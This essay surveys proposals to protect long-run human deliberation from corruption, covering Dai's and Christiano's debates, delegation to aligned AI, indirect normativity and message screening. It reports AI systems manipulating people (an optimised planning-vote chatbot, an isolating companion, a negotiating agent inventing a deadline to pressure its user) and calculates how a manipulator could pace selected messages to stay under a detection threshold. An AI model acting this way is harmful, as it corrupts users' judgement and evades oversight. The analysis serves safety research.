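# Proposed safeguards for protecting long-run human deliberation from corruption

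## What long-run deliberation is and how it could be corrupted

Deliberation is people thinking, learning and talking, alone or together, to work out what they want and what is right. Some writers on the long-term future argue that humanity should do much more of it, perhaps for centuries, before making irreversible choices. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill call such a period the long reflection. It would be worth little if someone could manipulate the thinking, or if it went wrong or stopped too soon. Philosophers and AI safety researchers have therefore proposed safeguards, such as shielding the people who deliberate from economic and military competition, screening the messages that reach them, building AI that helps people think without steering them, setting up institutions to continue the deliberation, and ruling out commitments that would prevent people from changing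 their minds later.

### Why protect it

People have often been sure of moral views that were wrong. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, the philosopher Evan Williams (2015) gives the example of the Romans, who thought themselves civilised for having abolished human sacrifice while they still crucified people and kept slaves. He doubts that any past society was free of blind spots that large, and sees no good reason to think the present generation is the first.

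Williams has a second argument that doesn't rely on history. Suppose a woman is 95% confident, on each of 15 separate questions, that her society is not doing something terrible, such as imprisoning too many people or doing too little about world poverty. If the questions are independent, the chance that she is right about all 15 is 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46%. She is therefore more likely than not to be wrong about at least one, despite being confident in each answer. This figure assumes independence, but moral views tend to be correlated, so someone who is right about one question may well be right about the next. Williams still thinks 46% is too generous, because a full list would have far more than 15 questions.

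Reversals can also happen within a lifetime. According to Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%*, 4% of American adults approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. A change in opinion cannot by itself show which majority was wrong, though few people now doubt that it was the one in 1958. Someone who thinks that morality is only whatever a society believes will not be troubled by these reversals, and Williams does not try to persuade them.

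He concludes only that we should treat moral inquiry as urgent and keep enough flexibility to change course. The case for thinking on a scale of centuries also depends on the possibility of lock-in, in which values or institutions become fixed for a very long time and later insight cannot change them. Past societies had no reliable way to cause lock-in, since rulers die and their children disagree with them. A group with powerful AI might manage it by instructing its systems to keep enforcing its beliefs after its members died. If the American majority of 1958 had been able to do that, the 4% would have stayed a minority.

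### Dai's two problems

In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, described two ways AI could corrupt human values even if it did what its users wanted.

One of them concerns AI that serves people faithfully, and it rests on an analogy with machine learning. A system that learns from examples responds well to inputs resembling those examples and may respond badly to anything else. Engineers call the move from familiar to unfamiliar inputs a distributional shift. Adversarial examples are worse, because someone has deliberately searched for inputs that cause errors. To make one from a photograph, an attacker calculates which tiny changes to the pixels will most raise the system's confidence in a wrong label, applies them, and repeats. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) describe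 a network that correctly recognises an elephant but confidently labels it a clock after changes that a person might dismiss as a blemish.

Dai suspects that human values have the same weakness. Evolution and upbringing fitted them to a narrow range of situations, and outside that range, judgments based on them may be close to random. He imagines someone playing a game on a very powerful computer who discovers that the game has evolved creatures that seem sentient. She has to decide whether she may switch it off, whether she may do so if she saves it first but never means to resume it, and whether it matters if identical creatures are living in another copy elsewhere. Her instincts offer little guidance, and leaving the game running is not a safe default, because it may tie up resources that could do far more good.

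AI could bring on such situations faster than people learn to think about them. Rohin Shah, summarising Dai's posts in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, gives the example of a paradise in which everyone takes pleasant drugs without side effects, and it seems unlikely that anyone would check whether this was what people had wanted. Even when nobody intends harm, an AI system that searches for whatever a person likes most may in effect be running the attacker's procedure on her, because what she responds to most strongly may exploit a flaw in her responses. For example, a widow might ask an AI companion for conversation in the evenings. It adapts to her until it is exactly the company she enjoys, and after a year her friends bore her and she no longer minds losing them.

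Experiments can partly test how far the analogy holds for humans. Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two versions of the same picture, one of which had been altered to make a neural network more likely to classify it as, for example, a cat. They then asked which version looked more like a cat, with no time limit. In three experiments with about 390 participants each, people chose the altered version somewhat more often than chance, and the bias grew with the size of the alteration. People therefore share the weakness, but alterations that change a network's answer influence human judgments only slightly. The experiments also tested only visual perception, so they are weak evidence about values.

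Dai thinks people probably behave sensibly only in a small range of possible situations, and badly outside it. He had once thought of human failings as something like software bugs, which show up in rare cases, but the analogy between people and AI systems changed his mind. A comment quoted on the wiki page *Human safety problem* describes the human being as "a really badly designed AI" that has passed its tests on a very narrow range of inputs.

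The other problem is deliberate manipulation, meaning influence chosen to produce a conclusion whether or not good reasoning supports it. If many people and groups have their own AI, each has a reason to use it to shift other people's values in a convenient direction. For example, a property developer's chatbot might answer residents' questions before a planning vote, trying thousands of phrasings and keeping the ones that lead people to stop caring about the park. This would be manipulation even if some of what the chatbot told them was true.

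Dai thinks that manipulating people is easier than defending them against manipulation. An attacker can easily measure success by checking whether the target has changed their mind, and AI systems learn well from measures of that kind. A defender has to separate manipulation from useful information, and it is unclear how to specify that distinction. A person could refuse all outside contact, since even a friend might be passing on something an AI wrote, but she would lose the conversations through which people's moral views improve. People who are unsure of their values suffer most from this. A zealot who cares only for the glory of his god can tell his AI to block every message that might change his mind, but people who think they still have things to learn can't do the same because they need to hear views that might change theirs.

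### Going wrong without help

Deliberation can also fail without a manipulator or an overhelpful machine. Dai raised this worry in comments on *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, a 2021 essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. People hold beliefs partly to show which group they belong to, much as they choose clothes, so standards of argument and evidence can drift as fashions do. New media can also unsettle these standards, and Dai gives cable news and social media as examples.

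Dai drew his examples from his own experience. Someone he had trusted with a great deal of his money became certain that the 2020 American election was stolen, and later feared for Dai's life because Dai was going to get a Covid vaccine. He also complained that people in local policy discussions had begun to judge arguments by the race and sex of whoever made them.

Dai guessed that failures of deliberation would easily destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that about 10% would be lost to failures that the wisest people now living could avoid, and a further 10% to harder ones. Neither based his figures on a calculation. They disagreed about whether people who talk themselves into bad ideas eventually recover. Christiano saw little evidence of widespread backsliding that never reverses, and Dai conceded that he had no direct evidence of it either, only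 of severe backsliding now. The marriage polls give Christiano's view some support, since a large majority did change its mind over six decades in a country where people remained free to argue about the question. The polls are weaker evidence about a society that could fix its opinions in place halfway through such a change. Christiano himself thought that most of the avoidable loss came from the power to lock in a poor view, more than from poor thinking as such.

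### When a change of values counts as corruption

A safeguard that froze everyone's values would prevent all corruption, but also all moral progress. The workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* therefore requires that AI neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. The main difficulty is distinguishing the two kinds of change.

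One young man joins a cult that cuts him off from his friends and keeps him short of sleep until he cares about nothing except the leader's approval. Another, a planter's son in 1840s Virginia, grows up believing slavery is right but changes his mind after years of reading and talking with people who have escaped it. Almost everyone would call the first change a corruption and the second an improvement, but it is surprisingly hard to find a test that separates them without assuming in advance which is which.

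A definition of corruption as any change the person would have refused beforehand correctly includes the cult recruit's change, since a year earlier he would have been appalled at what he was about to become. But it wrongly includes the planter's son's change, which would have appalled him too, because anyone who sincerely holds a bad value will object in advance to losing it. The definition also misses changes that arrive in small steps, because a person can accept each step by the values he held after the previous one and end up with values he would never have agreed to at the start.

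Asking whether people approve of a change afterwards gives the right answer in the slavery case, since the planter's son is glad that he changed. But the cult member is also glad, because his treatment was meant to make him glad, and a more skilful manipulator would have made his approval more complete.

Judging the process looks more promising, because it does not require anyone to decide first whether the new values are good. The tests are whether the person chose to begin, whether he could have slowed down or stopped, and whether other people hid things from him or wore him down. The years of reading pass these tests and the cult fails them, but cases in between are harder. Many people turned against slavery because of a sentimental novel or their neighbours' disapproval, so a strict standard of sound process would count much of actual moral progress as corruption. A lax standard would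 accept milder forms of the cult's influence, such as a video feed that fills up with one cause until the viewer adopts it. People can also reason openly and at leisure from terrible premises, as some learned defenders of slavery did.

The least problematic definition of value corruption is a change in someone's values produced by a process that they would reject if they understood it and were thinking well. The cult member would presumably reject what the cult did to him if he were rested and could see it clearly, while the planter's son would still approve of his reading. This definition depends on what counts as "thinking well". The usual standard is idealised deliberation, the thinking people would do with enough time, information and safety. Nobody can observe that directly, and describing it would require knowing which ways of reasoning about philosophical questions deserve trust. That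 is an open question in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how to do it reliably.

Some readers of Dai's post doubted that the idea made sense. One asked how a person's values could be mistaken, since they seem to be the only thing to check those values against. Dai answered that when someone judges an alien situation almost at random, there is little reason to treat that judgment as their real values, and that philosophical reasoning might show how to extend the parts of their values that make more sense. Elsewhere he compared ethics with mathematics, where people want their beliefs to be true, not merely to develop in a way they prefer. If ethics has truths of that sort, corruption can lead people away from them without their ever knowing.

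Another reader argued that the problem is hopeless if people can never recognise the situations in which their values misfire, and that people are immune if they can. This overlooks timing, since a person may recognise the mistake twenty years later, which is soon enough if she can still reverse what she did.

### The first replies

Shah thought the analogy with machine learning was weaker than it looked. He expected people's quick intuitions to be badly wrong in unfamiliar settings, but people can also reason explicitly, which should help them notice when something is odd. Explicit reasoning has worked in settings very different from those in which humans evolved, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to ones they handle correctly.

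Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree. But he said both can err in the same direction, as when someone reasons towards what they already want to believe, or someone can be so confident in one that it overrides the other. He thought the check often works against human manipulators, although he counted Nazism and cults among its failures. He doubted it would work against AI that searched much harder for ways around it. Shah agreed, on balance, that extremely persuasive but wrong arguments probably exist, though the case still seemed less clear to him than it is for images.

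In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah agreed that both problems were real and neglected but disagreed about the remedies. Philosophers have worked on these questions for thousands of years, and he was pessimistic about building AI that would do better on the first try without human feedback. He hoped instead to train the people who supervise AI to be more cautious and more humble about their own judgement. He thought deliberate corruption was one of many dangers in a world of competing superintelligent systems, which are AI systems that far exceed the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking. He would have preferred to avoid such a world, though he admitted that this seemed very hard.

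Replying under the same post, Christiano granted that some inputs make people behave badly and that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating someone. He described his disagreement with Dai as mild and quantitative, concerning how important the problem is and how much an extra researcher could achieve on it. He also questioned how much the analogy helps in practice, since fixing a person is quite unlike fixing software. He planned to continue his own work on getting AI to try to do what its users want. By 2021 he thought the value at stake in bad deliberation was comparable to that in AI alignment, and guessed that the problem received between a tenth and a hundredth as much investment.

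### Four stages of development

The safeguards that people have proposed since then differ a good deal in how far they have got. Four stages are enough to compare them:

- Stated principle: someone has said what ought to happen, but not how to bring it about.
- Specified design: someone has worked out who or what does each job, in enough detail for a critic to find the step that breaks.
- Laboratory or small-scale test: people have run some version of it and looked at the results.
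- Real use: people rely on it for decisions that matter to them.

A safeguard at a later stage of development is not necessarily more protective. One in daily use may have been tested against nothing worse than ordinary advertising and party politics, while one that is still only a design may be intended for superintelligent persuaders but have no evidence that it works.

Shah's hope of training more cautious supervisors, as he expressed it in 2018, was a stated principle. Dai had gone a little further. He suggested that AI should ultimately answer to idealised humans, such as detailed computer simulations of people living together in safe and familiar surroundings. In the meantime, it would learn from real people and stop relying on them if their values became corrupted. This is the beginning of a specified design, because it settles where the AI's goals come from and whose judgement prevails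 in a conflict. But Dai thought running the simulation directly would take an impractical amount of computing power, and his proposal leaves open how else the AI would work out what the simulated people would conclude.

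## Separating deliberation from competition

Dai's proposal takes the final say away from living people in case someone corrupts them, whereas Christiano wanted to leave it with them. In his 2021 essay, he worried that competition for money and power pushes people to adopt whatever beliefs help them win and to hand decisions to whatever AI is available first. His remedy is decoupling, which means making the result of deliberation independent of who is winning economic, political or military competition.

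### Handing the contest to AI

Suppose Alice and Bob want different things from the future, and neither trusts the other with it. At present, each has to divide their time between working out what they want and making sure they will still have some power once they know. Christiano's proposal begins by giving each of them an aligned AI, meaning one that tries to do what its user wants. Alice's AI competes on her behalf by running her businesses, protecting her from attack and, if necessary, fighting her wars. Bob's AI does the same for him.

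Neither AI needs to know what its user will eventually want. In the meantime, each gathers what Christiano calls flexible influence, such as money and infrastructure, which would be useful for almost any purpose. Alice and Bob go on living, learning and arguing at their own pace. After a while, their efforts would add so little to what the AIs achieve that Alice and Bob could stop thinking about the competition. When Alice has a clearer idea of what she wants, she tells her AI, and it uses the influence accordingly. If it has kept her safe and protected her from the competition's harmful effects, she should reach the same conclusion about what she wants whether it has been winning or losing.

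A more obvious plan is to pause the competition until Alice and Bob have settled their differences. But the pause would have to cover much more than fighting, because any economic development might give one of them an advantage later. Christiano did not dismiss a pause, but he thought it uncertain and distant enough that people would need a stopgap. A pause also shifts power. If it makes advanced AI or weapons less valuable, whoever has the most of them loses the most and will probably oppose it. Slowing the development of AI is a partial pause and raises some of the same difficulties.

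Alice and Bob could also compete now and think later, which needs no AI. But twenty years of competing would change them both before they started to think.

Misaligned AI entangles competition and deliberation further. If the most competitive AI systems seek power for themselves, Alice must either lose to Bob or strengthen a system that will later compete with her. In the worst case, whatever goals the most capable AI systems tend to have will determine the future. Christiano therefore saw alignment as one step towards decoupling deliberation from competition, and his plan can't begin until alignment has been achieved.

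### What a slow competitor loses

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal wealth. Bob does whatever makes his grow fastest, and it grows at 7% a year. Alice spends time deliberating and turns down some profitable opportunities until she has thought about them, so hers grows at 5%. After *n* years her share of the total is

1.05ⁿ / (1.05ⁿ + 1.07ⁿ).

After 50 years her wealth has multiplied by about 11.5 and Bob's by about 29.5, which leaves her with 28% of the total. Her share falls to 13% after a century and about 2% after two. She is far richer than when she started, which is enough if she only wants a comfortable life, but her share matters if she wants a say in what humanity does next. With an AI delegate that earned 7%, she would still hold half, however long she took to think.

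That depends on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, that AI serving human values can gain influence as effectively as any rival AI. The name comes from an argument about games such as noughts and crosses, in which both players have the same moves available and an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy herself, as though she were the second player. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists. Christiano treats the struggle to influence the future as a very rough version of such a game, with power in place of moves. Whatever plan a rival AI has, an aligned AI with similar resources should be able to use a similar one on its user's behalf.

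Alice's AI can't copy the rival's plan exactly. The rival plans for a definite goal, while Alice's AI has to adapt the plan to gather resources she can redirect later. Dai doubted that this would always work. People make mistakes that an ideal strategist would not, and an AI that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one that ignores its user. For example, Alice might reject a good plan because it is too complicated for her to follow.

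Christiano answered that Alice would tell her AI to make money and to make sure that she stayed in control of it, rather than give it detailed orders such as starting a car company because she had heard that they were profitable. Dai thought this was much broader than requests like arranging an appointment, which Christiano had in mind when he argued that such an AI would be safe. Christiano said that those narrower requests belonged to a step in training, and that the finished system would know as much as its rivals about which resources were worth having. Even so, Alice would have to remain in control of plans that she could not understand, and whether she could do so depends on what it takes for AI to be corrigible.

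People might also throw away their share. Christiano worried that some would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Others care little about the distant future and would put less effort into influencing it. He thought this would give unaligned systems a one-time advantage but not undermine the rest of the argument. Dai replied that a one-time advantage could still mean losing much of the future's value, if people would, on reflection, have wished they had cared more.

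Small handicaps add up when people deliberate for centuries. If Alice's delegate earned 6.8% while Bob's earned 7%, she would have about 48% after 50 years, which she might not mind. After 500 years she would have 28%, the same share she would have had after 50 years with no delegate. Some handicap seems likely, since a rival AI with no people to look after would not have to spend resources protecting them. But no economy could grow at 7% for 500 years. Christiano expected technology to come close to its limits within 50 to 100 years, which would leave a slightly slower delegate less time to fall behind.

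### Trials with AI negotiators

People have begun to delegate small parts of competition to AI. Anthropic's *Project Deal* was a week-long classified-ads market in the company's San Francisco office in December 2025, in which 69 employees each had $100 to spend. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and for how much, and then Claude agents did all the bargaining. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, the stronger models got better prices, and the people with weaker agents didn't notice that they were losing out. For decoupling, their failure to notice is a bigger problem than the prices. Alice is supposed to be thinking about something else, so she may not find out that her delegate is inferior until she comes back to use what it has gathered.

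Simulated negotiations give some idea of how much an AI agent's ability affects the deal it gets. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), buyers with weaker agents paid roughly 2% more than buyers whose agents were as strong as the seller's. The effect was larger in the supply-chain negotiations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026). Within one company's family of models, the more capable agent took a bigger share whether it was buying or selling, and differences in ability moved the split by about 17 percentage points. Differences in patience moved it by about 40 points. This is mildly encouraging for people who want to take their time, provided that their AI can wait too. However, both firms in a contract negotiation want a deal, which may not be true of a rival trying to seize territory.

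*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) reviews two remedies for unequal agents: guaranteeing everyone a basic service, and giving agents credentials so that they deal only with others of similar ability. Both might work in a market with a regulator, but in the contest that Christiano described, a stronger party would have to accept an opponent of similar ability when it could face a weaker one.

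A delegate can also disturb the thinking it is supposed to protect. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), an agent bargaining over firewood, food and water consulted its user about an offer, but invented a two-minute time limit and threatened to finalise the deal unless the user objected in time. Alice would be in the same position if her AI kept telling her that Bob was about to overtake her and that she had to decide tonight. It would be making her deliberate at the speed of the competition, even if it did so only to get her a better deal.

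Delegated bargaining has been tested on a small scale. Decoupling as a whole is more than a stated principle but not yet a full design. Christiano explained who would do what clearly enough for critics to find weak steps. He found several himself, but had only tentative suggestions for fixing them.

### Persuasion

Christiano never expected to separate deliberation from competition completely, because persuasion is part of both. Alice can't work everything out alone. Bob has had experiences she hasn't, and some arguments may only be made well by someone who believes them. Yet whenever they talk, each has a motive to leave out inconvenient facts or play on the other's fears. Each also has a motive to become smarter quickly, since whoever does so first will be able to manipulate the other. Alice might prefer to go slowly but still feel she has to rely on an AI she doesn't trust, because Bob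 may already be relying on one.

Alice and Bob could deliberate apart, possibly for a very long time. Their AIs could keep trading, but Alice and Bob would have to stop learning from each other, and each would lose a critic who had no reason to be kind. Or they could agree not to race ahead or use certain kinds of manipulation. A whole society could adopt such rules, or it could divide into communities with their own rules. Christiano thought that people might need to make these agreements early, before someone could manipulate the rules in their own favour. Dai complained in 2021 that almost nobody was studying how to define manipulation for this purpose or how to enforce a ban on it. Software that screened Bob's messages to Alice would also need a definition of manipulation.

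Separation also makes it hard to meet again. While Alice and Bob are apart, Bob may decide to treat Alice as an enemy, and if he has become persuasive enough, it would be dangerous for her to talk to him to find out. Christiano suggested that they might show each other details of their histories, or that each might join a new community built to have origins the other could trust. He called these approaches exotic. One reader of the essay feared that small groups whose members trusted each other would continue to deliberate well, but that mistrust between groups would stop their insights from spreading.

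Any limit on persuasion would also leave some people worse off. Under most versions of decoupling, people who can afford a lot of advertising, or whose opinions are most persuasive when expressed forcefully, would lose an advantage. While they still have that advantage, they may use it to prevent the change.

### Agreements before anyone has won

If the AIs compete at machine speed while Alice and Bob talk at human speed, one side may be far ahead before the two of them have agreed on anything. Suppose each has an even chance of ending up with 90% of the world's resources, leaving 10% for the other. Before they know who will win, both have good reason to promise an equal split, because it keeps their average share at 50% and removes the risk of being left with 10%. Once Alice knows she has won, an equal split would reduce her share by 40 percentage points, so she has little reason to offer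 one if she has not already promised it. They could rush to reach a full agreement before then, but that might commit them to answers they would have preferred to spend years considering.

Christiano suggested that the competing parties quickly agree on something much smaller. They could promise to stay ignorant of who was winning until they had worked out a proper settlement. Their AIs would know this but would have to keep it from them. Or the parties could promise to divide the resources, long after the competition was over, according to an accurate prediction of what they would have agreed to if they had never learned the result.

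Christiano had a stranger idea for a winner who had promised nothing. Alice wins, waits until technology is far more advanced, and simulates what Bob would have done if he had won. If the simulated Bob treats the defeated Alice generously, she treats the real Bob generously. But Bob might have run the same kind of simulation if he had won. So when Alice sees that she has won, she has to consider that she may be a simulation the real Bob is running to decide how well to treat the real Alice. If neither can tell who really won, they can negotiate almost as though the contest were still undecided. This only works if the simulation is extremely good and the winner chooses to run it. Christiano said he had no real answer to the problem of early winners, though it worried him less than persuasion did.

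The time available may also be short. Christiano imagined ordinary biological people deliberating for at least ten years, perhaps as long as a generation, but said even this might be unrealistic. His tentative best guess was that people would first quickly make agreements to protect those who wanted to go slowly. Individuals would then spend the following years or decades deciding what to do with their shares.

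One reader asked about space, where some competitors racing to claim territory would end up too far apart ever to communicate again, so people could no longer deliberate together. Christiano expected strong global coordination before that happened. He also estimated that each year of waiting would lose only about a billionth of the future's value, so a thousand years of thought would lose about a millionth. The pressure to hurry comes almost entirely from the fear that someone else will go first, which an enforceable agreement could remove.

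### Errors that competition catches

Protecting people from competition also protects them from some of the consequences of being wrong. Christiano imagined a community whose bad habits of argument lead it to misjudge the facts and reach mad conclusions about what to do with its wealth. Normally, people with more accurate views would overtake it. If deliberation were perfectly decoupled from competition, the community would keep its full share of the wealth, as would a person who never thought about what their share was for. Christiano found this frightening, and admitted that he was often glad to think competition would make some bad habits obsolete.

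A careful group could supply some of the discipline that competition provides by looking for choices that would make it lose in open competition and asking whether it still endorsed them. A religious order might find that its hours of prayer reduced its income and decide that they were worth it. An investment club would find it harder to justify keeping forecasts that repeatedly lost money. Christiano also hoped to preserve less dangerous kinds of competition, such as countries trying to be better places to live. He considered temporary restrictions as well, which people would escape once they had shown a fairly high level of competence. Whoever decided what counted as competent would have a good deal of power over everyone who had not yet qualified.

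Dai's reply went further, suggesting that deliberation may have got as far as it has only because of competition, and that hardly anyone knows how to do it well without that pressure. By his account, today's standards of argument came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to match their rivals' standard of living. If the pressure stopped, those standards could drift as fashions do, with nothing to correct them. A community might then make lasting mistakes, and an AI that protected it from outsiders would also protect those mistakes.

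Christiano thought that he and Dai disagreed about how many communities would go wrong. If only a few would, it is useful for competition to weed them out, but if nearly all would, humanity might have to keep splitting into groups and letting some of them fail. He saw little evidence that nearly all would. In the decoupled world he had in mind, everyone had secure property and a good life, and he pointed out that many scenarios in which societies slide backwards depend on threats of violence and insecure property. He guessed that competition might halve the 10% of the future's value that he expected people to lose through avoidable failures. He preferred to deal with that loss by restricting binding commitments, so that a community that had gone wrong could still recover. Dai asked what would motivate such a community to recover.

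Historical evidence can't settle this, because no large society has ever been free of rivals. American opinion on interracial marriage reversed while the country was competing with others, so the polls don't show how people reason when nothing threatens them. A reader of Christiano's essay raised a related doubt. People think and argue partly to look clever or loyal, which helps them find allies, partners and jobs. If AI takes over the competing, nobody knows what will happen to that motive. Much of it might survive, since an AI can earn money for Alice but can't easily make her friends admire her.

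### Acting on what people would conclude

Alice and Bob can still corrupt each other, however well their AIs defend them. A stronger form of isolation is to have AI act on what people would conclude in safe surroundings, even when they now say something else. Dai proposed a version of this in 2018, suggesting that AI should answer to simulated people living together somewhere familiar. He thought the AI should start working out the simulated people's conclusions as soon as it could, without waiting for real people to contradict one another, because something might have corrupted everyone in the same direction. It would also have to resist any attempt by real people to change its final goal. This protects the goal from corrupted users, but it also prevents real people from correcting it if the designers have described the simulated people badly.

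Shah at first said that he would often trust real people in a difficult situation over imaginary people reasoning about it from a distance. He cited an account of the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had considered waterboarding an acceptable interrogation technique but quickly changed his mind when he underwent it himself. Christiano answered that the simulated people could have any experience they thought would improve their judgement, with the advantage that they could wait until they were ready. Shah accepted this, but still wondered whether they would choose an experience as unpleasant as waterboarding when they were only deciding what should happen to somebody else.

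*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) had already given a mathematical version. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to find out what is good instead of a list of good things. Christiano's definition starts with data from one person's brain and picks out a mathematical model that accounts for them. It then gives the modelled person an imaginary computer with unlimited power. She can use it to make herself a pleasant place to live, create colleagues and think for as long as she likes. The process ends by producing a number, which the real AI tries to make as high as possible. She and her colleagues can study the AI before they settle the number, so they can reward it for, say, replacing itself with a better system.

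The AI doesn't have to run this process. It only has to reason about what the result would be, much as a mathematician can prove things about a number too large to write down. For instance, it might infer that the person would give a low score to a world full of torture. Propagandists can't influence the person because she exists only in a definition.

This design is specified precisely enough for readers to dispute individual steps, but nobody has come close to building it. Christiano thought it was the first precise goal for an AI that would not obviously lead to terrible results, though he did not consider it an adequate solution.

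One problem with this proposal is that the simulated person may realise her situation is hypothetical. In the discussion of *Formalizing value extrapolation*, the forum post in which Christiano introduced the idea, a reader imagined kidnapping Christiano and keeping him in a box for the rest of his life to answer an obvious moral question, such as whether to cure a man of cancer. The reader thought that Christiano might become mentally ill after ten years, or give the wrong answer out of spite, and that a simulated copy of him would do the same. Christiano replied that someone with unlimited computing power could make herself comfortable and create company. But he conceded that she would notice early on that her situation was hypothetical, and that in her place he would change his mind about how much hypothetical people matter. Dai worried that if people's values are partly selfish, the simulated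 deliberators may tell the AI to look after them, leaving nothing for the biological people who built it.

The AI may also predict her wrongly. Dai illustrated this with a cryptographic hash, a short code that anyone can calculate from data but that nobody can practically turn back into the data. Suppose the definition contained only a hash of the brain data and an instruction to search every possibility until one matched. On an imaginary computer with unlimited power, the search would succeed, so the definition would still pick out the same woman and she would still condemn torture. A real AI could not carry out the search, so it could not learn from the definition that she would condemn torture. Dai doubted that an early AI could work out enough about her even from the original brain data. Christiano suggested that it could use people's understanding of one another, or ask them. Dai did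 not see what it could ask, since nobody knows how to define a word like "torture" in terms that such a system could use.

A small error in predicting her first decisions about her surroundings could grow into a different conclusion, because those decisions would affect all the later ones. Another reader worried that the AI might try to improve its prediction by using up everything within reach for computing power, including the world whose future it was supposed to ask about.

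Christiano later changed the design to reduce both problems. In the newer version, the deliberators are people living in the real world under their AI's protection, and the AI predicts what they would say about their own future. Ideally they would be indistinguishable from the people who will actually exist, so none could conclude that their world was only hypothetical. He also hoped that such people would be easier for an AI to predict than someone alone with an infinite computer. Dai answered that the AI might still have to predict people in very unlikely futures, a skill that an AI good at gaining power would have had no reason to learn.

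Christiano did not think the strongest form of this version could work either. The deliberators might grow wiser and realise that the AI had made a bad mistake early in their history. If they reported it, the AI would choose a different path and their own world would never come about, so they would have a strong reason to say that everything was fine.

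## Screening messages for manipulation

Living people, unlike simulated ones, have to deal with messages from outsiders. If Alice wants to learn from Bob but doesn't trust him, she can have her own AI read his messages first. The AI might block a message, pass it on with a warning, or let her read it and then give less weight to the conclusions she drew from it.

Christiano described an arrangement like this in 2021, in the comments under a short story he had written about AI going wrong. Dai had asked how the people in the story avoided hostile messages without retreating into a bubble of trusted people and machines. Christiano answered that automated systems would look at most messages before he did and tell him what effect each was meant to have, so that he could decide whether to read it and how to respond. His AI would explain the error in any false claim and help him follow his preferred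 policy on threats. The essay *Risks from AI persuasion* lists a similar idea among its ways to protect society, in which individuals use machine learning to filter out manipulative content and keep what is informative.

Christiano thought that filtering was the smaller part of the answer. He would not look at messages from strangers at all, and people who wanted his attention would usually have to put down a deposit or accept legal liability for harm. Suppose Bob must deposit $1,000 with each message to Alice, and loses it if her AI later shows the message was manipulative. Even if the AI catches only one attempt in ten, 100 such messages will cost him about $10,000. Most people today are safe from bullets because someone polices the places they go, and Christiano expected something similar for information.

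He also expected some people to be more careful than others, as they are with computer security. The most easily manipulated people would lose influence over the future for a time, but might regain it later through states that still cared about their welfare. That is a large concession, because those people's deliberation needs protecting too.

Screening depends on the AI's ability to spot a harmful message. Christiano argued that recognising manipulation takes about as much skill as producing it. Suppose Bob's AI drafts a thousand messages and sends the one most likely to win Alice over for bad reasons. Bob's AI has to predict her reaction to each draft, and an equally capable AI working for Alice can make the same prediction about the message that arrives. If this is right, attackers have less of an advantage than Dai thought in 2018. But Alice's AI also has to know whether the reasons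 are bad, and most of the exchange was about this question.

### Discounting a message

Christiano set out a simple model with three judgements. Suppose Alice is wondering whether it is wrong to eat fish, and her answer is a confidence level from 0 to 100.

- X is the answer she would reach through idealised deliberation.
- X′ is the answer she actually reaches, after reading and talking with real people.
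- X″ is her AI's best guess at X, and the AI acts on it.

Bob wants to change what the AI does. He sends Alice a message that will change X′, hoping that X″ will follow.

Suppose the AI estimates X at 50, and Bob's message adds 20 to whatever Alice would otherwise have said. She reads it and says 70. If the AI accounts for the message's effect, it will subtract the 20 and keep its estimate at 50, whereas without any information about the message it would raise its estimate. If the message would make Alice say 90 whatever she thought before, her answer contains no information about X, and the AI should ignore it.

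The general result follows from the way a good estimate works. If the AI expected its estimate to rise from 50 to 60, on average, once it had seen Alice's reply, it would already have reason to say 60. So when the AI knows everything that Bob knows, including that he is sending the message,

average X″ after the message = X″ before the message.

Alice's reply may still change the AI's estimate, but the possible rises and falls balance out on average. Bob could predict the direction only if he knew something the AI didn't, and the model assumes he doesn't.

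This protects the AI's estimate but not Alice. She may still sincerely say 90 while her AI acts on 50. Christiano acknowledged that an AI that deferred to people would do more than treat their judgements as evidence, so the model leaves open how much say Alice would have. No one has defined the ideal process that produces X, either. Other people's opinions are also evidence about X, but Bob may know things about those people that Alice's AI does not.

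### Many small pushes

Bob's messages can be subtler than one that adds 20. Christiano considered an attacker whose AI writes several things that an ordinary person might say and sends whichever would move the target furthest, so an honest friend could have written any of the messages that Alice receives.

Suppose each honest message shifts her opinion by a random amount, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If Bob always sends the most favourable of five such messages, the average shift is about 1.16, and after 20 messages her opinion has drifted by about 23. Twenty honest messages would mostly cancel out and typically leave her about 4.5 from where she began, since the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of messages. They would produce a drift of 23 about once in ten million times. An AI that could measure each shift would have reason to suspect manipulation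 much sooner, because after seven messages the drift is already three times what seven honest messages would typically produce.

Bob could do more damage before the drift becomes obvious by selecting less often. If he selects from five drafts only once in every five messages, and sends the others as they come, the average shift per message falls to 0.23. The drift then takes about 170 messages to reach three times the typical honest amount. By that point he has moved Alice's opinion by about 40, compared with 8 at the same threshold when he selected every message.

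These calculations assume that honest messages push equally in both directions, which is unlikely if one side has the better case. If the planter's son in 1840s Virginia exchanges letters with people who have escaped slavery, and each honest letter shifts him by 1.16 on average, he will have moved by about 23 after 20 letters. He would have moved just as far if someone had sent him the most persuasive of five drafts each time. The shift is therefore not evidence of manipulation unless his filter already has an estimate of how far sound arguments would have moved him. Bob's AI can tell that it is manipulating Alice because it has access to the four drafts it discarded, whereas Alice's AI has only the message Bob sent.

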